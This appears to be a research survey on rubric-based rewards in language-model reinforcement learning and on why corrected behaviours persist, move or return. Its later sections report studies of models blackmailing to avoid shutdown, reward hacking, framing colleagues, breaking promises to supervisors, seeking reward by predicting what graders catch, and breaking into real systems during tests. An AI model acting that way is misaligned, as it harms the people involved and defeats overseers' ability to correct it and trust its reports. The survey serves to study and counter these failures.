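EvoLM rewards a rubric for helping a small frozen judge to separate a preferred answer from a worse one:

**generator's reward = 0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the other) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has the required format, otherwise 0)**

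The format term is needed because a rubric could produce a large gap in scores even if the judge can't read it reliably. The format term is worth as much as a gap of about 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7). A malformed rubric with a gap of 0.6 earns 0.42, while a valid one with a gap of 0.2 earns 0.44.

The generator can still develop artefacts. In Chen and colleagues' fixed-schedule run, the share of rubrics in a valid format rose from 70% at step 200 to 99% at step 600, then fell to 82% by step 1,000. A well-formed criterion that favours padding is much harder to detect than a malformed rubric, which a program can easily catch.

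How the system chooses the preferred answer determines whether the generator learns to favour such a fault. EvoLM needs no human labels, and one of its three ways of making pairs treats an answer from the current policy as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. This is reasonable if training is improving the answers, but a spreading artefact also appears more often in later answers. If its frequency has risen from 10% to 50%, it appears only in the later answer in 45% of pairs and only in the earlier one in 5%. A criterion that rewards the artefact would then match the assumed preference in nine out of ten pairs where the answers differ on it. Li and colleagues also use pairs made by two other methods, which weakens this effect.

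RACE takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a saved group and rewards the rubric generator for widening the gap between their scores while keeping their order. If the old rubric gave a padded answer 0.86 and a clean one 0.82, a new rubric that puts the padded answer ahead by 0.05 earns the maximum reward of 1, while one that puts the clean answer ahead by 0.05 earns −1. The generator therefore learns to make the old ranking clearer, even when that ranking is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested benchmark performance and how well the rubrics ranked known good and bad answers, but not whether any artefact became more common.

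*EvoRubrics* trains the rubric generator against the policy at every step. The two share a base model, but each has its own additional parameters. The policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge grades every answer under every rubric. Each answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric gets a higher reward if its scores vary widely between answers, so the generator has to find new differences as the policy improves. But the scores can vary because of an irrelevant feature, such as a program that appears in half of the answers.

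Three other terms in the generator's reward limit this. They favour criteria that cover different aspects of an answer, resemble a reference rubric, and help the policy revise its answers in ways that score better on the reference rubric. To see whether the reference was necessary, the researchers also trained a version without it. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical prompts, as percentages of the available points on the medical tests and of prompts on which the model met every constraint in FollowBench, a test of general instruction-following:

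| Model | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After imitating a stronger model | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Then trained on the fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then trained with *EvoRubrics*, with reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Then trained with *EvoRubrics*, without reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the reference, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench Hard, which comes from the same collection as the training prompts. On the other two tests it did worse than before reinforcement learning, much like the model trained on fixed rubrics. The reference seems to prevent the policy and generator from specialising too narrowly. A frozen generator beat the fixed rubrics but did worse than the trained one. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

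### Rewards that cannot be compared across steps

Because stricter criteria can lower the average reward by themselves, developers need a way to separate their effect from changes in the policy.

Suppose the policy's answers average 0.80. A stricter rubric gives the same answers 0.70, and 20 steps later the policy's new answers average 0.76. The curve has fallen by 0.04 even though the policy has improved. Rescoring the old answers with the new rubric separates the two effects:

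**change in average reward = effect of the new criteria + effect of the new policy = −0.10 + 0.06**

This requires saved answers and extra grading, but only when the criteria change. The result depends on which rubric the developer uses as the standard, because an answer can improve under the new criteria and get worse under the old ones.

*RARE* limits the problem by keeping the number of criteria and their maximum points constant, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1, but the meaning of a given reward still changes. Scripts that had earned full marks on the original criteria averaged 0.82 on the fault-based criteria that replaced them. In a rubric of six equally weighted criteria, one such replacement lowers the average reward by 0.03. For the shared rubrics, the system rejects any revision that moves the average by more than 0.35, which still allows large jumps.

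The researchers also graded new scripts under both the old and the new criteria. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of training, the average score rose from 0.943 to 0.957 on the old criteria and from 0.906 to 0.931 on the new ones. Because both rose, an easier standard cannot explain the improvement. About 10% of the final scripts fell short of full marks on the old criteria, although no script in the original groups had. Some of this drop is expected, because the system chose those criteria when all eight scripts happened to pass.

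### The price of extra judging

Every method adds work, but the papers measure it in different units:

| System | Main source of extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| EvoRS | More scores per answer, and a designer agent every five steps | 802 seconds per step, against 511 with one fixed rubric |
| RACE | Training the rubric generator | 1,024 gradings per generator update, against 512 per policy update |
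| *RARE*, fault-based | Writing replacements and rescoring answers | 7.8% more model requests |
| AMARIS | Analysing every rollout | 2.7 million tokens per step |

The designer agent accounts for only about a sixth of EvoRS's extra time. Most of the rest probably comes from grading each answer with several parts of the reward. RACE reduces grading by updating the generator only when needed. Its 500 policy updates and 200 generator updates took about 461,000 gradings, whereas 500 of each would take 768,000 at the same rates. *EvoRubrics* grades every answer with every rubric, so four answers and four rubrics require 16 gradings per prompt instead of four.

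AMARIS used about 1.1 billion tokens over 400 steps, but most of this work can happen in the background. Pausing training for each update made the run about 92% longer than one with fixed rubrics. Continuing to train with a rubric at most one version old made it only about 5% longer, and benchmark scores differed by no more than 0.4 points. The delay could matter more for a fast-spreading artefact, since the policy would train for another step without the correction.

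### When one model family does everything

The systems differ in how closely the models that write and apply the criteria are related to the policy, and so perhaps in the risk that these models overlook its habits:

| System | Policy | Writes or revises criteria | Judge during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRS | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| RACE | Qwen3-8B | The policy itself | Qwen3-1.7B |
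| *RARE* (scripts) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
| AMARIS | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| *EvoRubrics* | Qwen3-4B or 8B | The same base model | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| EvoLM | Qwen3-8B | The policy itself | Qwen3-1.7B |

In the main experiments with RACE and EvoLM, Qwen models served as the policy, the rubric generator and the judge. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 apply the finished rubrics to pairs of known good and bad answers, and RACE's rubrics still beat EvoLM's. This tests whether the criteria work with another judge, but the rubrics could still miss a habit that the generator shares with the policy. *EvoRubrics* warns that training the generator and policy from one base model may amplify shared biases, and leaves this risk to future work.

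EvoRS offers a partial test, because three models from other families graded the final answers. On WritingBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 scored EvoRS about three points above the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-Terra scored it only 0.2 points above. GPT-5.6-Terra also scored both fixed-rubric models below the untrained one, while the other two judges scored them higher. A developer who used only one judge could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether training had improved the writing, depending on which judge they chose.

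For *RARE*, five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from fault-based replacements in 38 pairs and the one from fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear preference in the other nine. The students judged overall quality, so they could prefer a script even if it showed a habit noticeable only across hundreds of outputs.

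## When a corrected behaviour persists, moves or returns

A correction can make a habit less frequent on the training prompts and still fail later. The habit may survive in situations that training did not cover, or it may pass to the next model through reused data, as the creature words in OpenAI's models plausibly passed to GPT-5.5.

### Habits that survive filtering

Developers often fine-tune a new model on an older model's responses, so deleting the responses that show a habit seems an obvious way to stop it from spreading. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model:

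- **Negative emotion:** a judge rated the model's expressions of emotion from 0 to 10 while a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
- **Date confusion:** the model summarised documents dated 2026, and a judge checked whether it doubted that the year really was 2026.
- **Blackmail:** a judge checked whether the model resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

To find where the traits came from, the team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that did not show the traits. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only the teacher model that wrote the responses. The student still blackmailed and doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when it was trained on Olmo's own training responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Responses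 from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar result to Olmo's. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, whichever teacher wrote the responses, and the team did not investigate its cause further.

These results helped the team judge seven possible reasons why filtering fails:

| Possible reason | Verdict for blackmail and date confusion |
|---|---|
| The remaining responses contain mild versions of the trait | Still possible |
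| The model infers a character from the responses, and that character has the trait | Still possible |
| A teacher with the same initial parameters passes on traits through unrelated text | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different initial parameters |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts a Gemini character it met in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
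| The prompts leave the right behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because the traits also appeared with Olmo's prompts |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the responses | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Unlikely, because a different teacher removed it |

The team next changed the data for small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's removed date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

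In an invented example of how this can happen, 100 of 1,000 prompts involve dates. Each Gemini response adds 5 points of evidence for date confusion if the prompt involves dates and 0.2 if it doesn't. Olmo's responses subtract the same amounts, and the student acquires the trait if the total is positive.

| Date prompts | Other prompts | Total in the example | Date confusion in DeepMind's experiment |
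|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | +680 | Present |
| Dropped | Gemini | +180 | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | −320 | Absent |
| Gemini | Olmo | +320 | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo | −180 | Absent |

Dropping the date prompts removes the strongest evidence for the trait but adds none against it, so the result depends on the weak evidence in the other 900 responses. In the real case, Google DeepMind could not tell whether the weak evidence was mild date confusion or signs of a character that would doubt the date.

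Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that training passes on this tendency. Blackmail was also easier to reintroduce. It increased when Gemini's responses were used for just 89 prompts on which one of the models had refused a request.

Olmo itself probably avoided blackmail because it was not capable enough to notice the opportunity, but that does not explain the change in Gemini. After training on Olmo's data, Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often, yet it was the least likely to attempt blackmail when it noticed.

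The study suggests that developers who reuse rollouts should replace a faulty response with a good one to the same prompt instead of deleting the example. The replacement should come from a model without the habit. It may still introduce that model's other habits, since the students' scores tended to move in the same direction as their teachers'.

A habit may also form before reinforcement learning begins, in which case changing the reward comes too late to prevent it. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other model families.

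### Hacks that affect other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in its coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems whose tests had three deliberate loopholes.

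In one set-up, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to exploit them at most settings of the KL penalty. In another, the prompt said nothing about the loopholes, but the models had previously trained on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents describing them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, while the GPT-OSS models did not. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on the documents:

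| Model | Overall misalignment score | Rate of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase in misalignment came from the test in which the model could frame a colleague. The increase was clear for Olmo 32B compared with a model trained the same way without loopholes. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its comparison model also became slightly more misaligned. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiments. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. Learning to hack can therefore affect other behaviour, but it did not do so consistently in these experiments.

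Some models stopped hacking and later learned it again, so a developer who stopped checking after the first decline would have missed its return.

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so using it no longer means disobeying them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partial remedy because it reduces the conflict between what developers ask for and what the reward reinforces, but cites evidence that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom also tested the technique, but one of them later agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made the results hard to interpret. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else the model learns from the hack, so even when it works, the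 model may keep using the hack in training.

### Corrections that work only on similar cases

Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test gave the model a goal and tools to pursue it. In situations that safety training had not covered, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, partly from science fiction.

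The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the tests, using only responses in which the assistant behaved well. They then improved the reasons that the responses gave for behaving well. They did this by adding instructions about ethics when generating the responses and removing those instructions before training. Another dataset reversed the situation: a user faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

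| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with better reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on these tests. But in a separate automated audit, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model that had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a test less able to detect misalignment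 without substantially reducing the misalignment.

The quality of the advice also mattered. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Other kinds of broad training also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to chat tasks made the model improve faster on the misalignment tests, even though the tasks never required the tools.

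A developer correcting a habit could follow the same approach by training on varied tasks and keeping some very different ones for testing. But broad training does not fix a faulty reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can also stop a habit because it expects the grader to penalise it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this kind of reward-seeking from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. If a model could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks correct.

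Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain feature and users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse:

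**grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it**

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the conflicting one. The grader's preference has to conflict with users' preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. In some experiments, the grader's preference conflicted instead with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

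The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The documents described either the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the other way round:

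| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later. For neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader gap increased on average across 14 sets of tasks, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. But of the four sets the team examined most closely, only two showed a clear increase against every rival authority, and the other two gave mixed evidence.

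To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Learning to hack also increased the gap. On one style feature, the average gap rose from 33 points to 86 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

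In December 2026, vigji tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3 for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* Olmo 3 has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as automatic tests. The effect did not appear. This does not contradict the measurements on o3, but it is evidence against assuming that RLVR always produces reward-seeking.

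Reward-seeking could make a change in feedback look more successful than it is. Suppose developers add a criterion against irrelevant code. One policy may become less inclined to write such code anywhere, while another learns only that it is now penalised on this kind of task. If both stop writing irrelevant code during training, they receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour the more general change. The difference would appear later, when developers remove the criterion or the model meets a task it does not expect to be graded.

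The rates for o3 illustrate how large this difference could be. Let b be the share of situations in which the model believes that the grader rewards honesty, and suppose it believes that the grader rewards completion in the rest:

**rate of broken promises = b × rate under the first belief + (1 − b) × rate under the second**

If b is 100%, the late version breaks 9% of its promises and the early version breaks 24%. If b is 50%, the late version breaks 48% and the early version breaks 32%. The late version is more honest only when b is above about 76%. This calculation is only illustrative, because the documents also changed what the model believed about OpenAI's leadership and may have made honesty more prominent in general.

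Frequent changes to the criteria might also encourage reward-seeking, since a policy that can tell what is currently rewarded has an advantage over one that behaves the same way everywhere. However, systems such as DR Tulu write new criteria after the rollouts, so the policy could only guess them from the prompt and from past rewards. Whether evolving criteria produce more reward-seeking than fixed ones is still unknown.

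More varied training tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts what each grader rewards still earns full reward. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training. Developers could measure the grader gap before and after changing the feedback. If the fault becomes rarer while the gap grows, the improvement may depend on the model predicting that it will be graded.

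### When the judge misses the fault

The calculations of penalty size assumed that the judge always catches the fault. If it catches only some cases, the average penalty is smaller, and the trait declines only under this condition:

**chance of detection × penalty weight > D**

A penalty of 0.10 is twice as large as a reward advantage of 0.05, but it fails if the judge catches only 40% of cases, because the average penalty is then 0.04. False alarms weaken the penalty further, since outputs without the fault also lose reward. What counts is the difference between the two rates:

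**(chance of detection − chance of a false alarm) × penalty weight > D**

For a trait with D = 0.05, the penalty weight has to exceed these values:

| Faulty outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Penalty weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 5% | No penalty is large enough |

Developers can make up for poor detection with a larger penalty, but this also increases the penalty for clean outputs that the judge wrongly flags. In the fourth row, one clean output in 20 receives a penalty at least as large as the reward for a correct answer. Improving the judge, as EvoRS's designer agent did, avoids this problem.

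Training can favour forms of a behaviour that the judge does not detect, because they keep the reward advantage and avoid the penalty. The share of flagged outputs can then fall faster than the behaviour itself. Suppose the judge flags 1% of outputs and makes no false alarms. The true rate is 2% if it catches half of the cases and 10% if it catches a tenth. People can estimate what the judge misses by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs. A second detector that is not used in the reward can also help, since the policy has not trained against it.

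Thorough testing can miss serious faults too. In September 2026, Anthropic examined several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Such tests are useful as long as developers do not also train on close copies of them, because that training could improve the results without correcting the wider problem.

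A reward-seeking model's estimate of the chance of detection can matter as much as the actual chance. If the estimate fell to zero in Meinke's example model, the model might cheat even though the judge was as accurate as before.

### Removing the cause or penalising the symptom

A penalty leaves the trait's original reward advantage in place, so the trait can spread again when the penalty stops. Removing the cause, such as a style reward that favours goblins, takes away the advantage but does not by itself make an established habit rarer. The trait equation shows the difference. Suppose a trait has D = 0.05 and appears in 20% of outputs. Developers correct it for 64 steps, then continue training for 64 more without a penalty:

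| Correction | Rate after 64 steps | Rate after 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% |
| Penalty of 0.10, then no penalty | 1% | 20% |
| Cause removed | 20% | 20% |
| Cause removed and penalty of 0.10, then no penalty | 0.04% | 0.04% |

In this idealised policy, the penalty alone suppresses the trait only temporarily, and removing the cause alone leaves the trait at 20%. Doing both makes the trait rare permanently. Real models are less predictable because other rewards and fine-tuning data can also affect the trait. A permanent penalty would also work, but only in training that includes it, and developers would have to carry it over to every later model whose reward has the same flaw.

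Developers have to find a cause before they can remove it, and Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures is meant to help them do so. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic usually proposes a cause and tests it experimentally, for example by training with and without a suspect environment. The team then looks for a correction that also works on a test unlike the training data, applies it to a large run, and monitors that run for unexpected effects.

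Sometimes a behaviour comes from pretraining, as Qwen's Python code did, and there is no faulty reward to remove. Pretraining the model again would cost far more than penalising irrelevant code. Replacing the fine-tuning responses that contain such code might also work, and would not depend on a judge catching every case during reinforcement learning.
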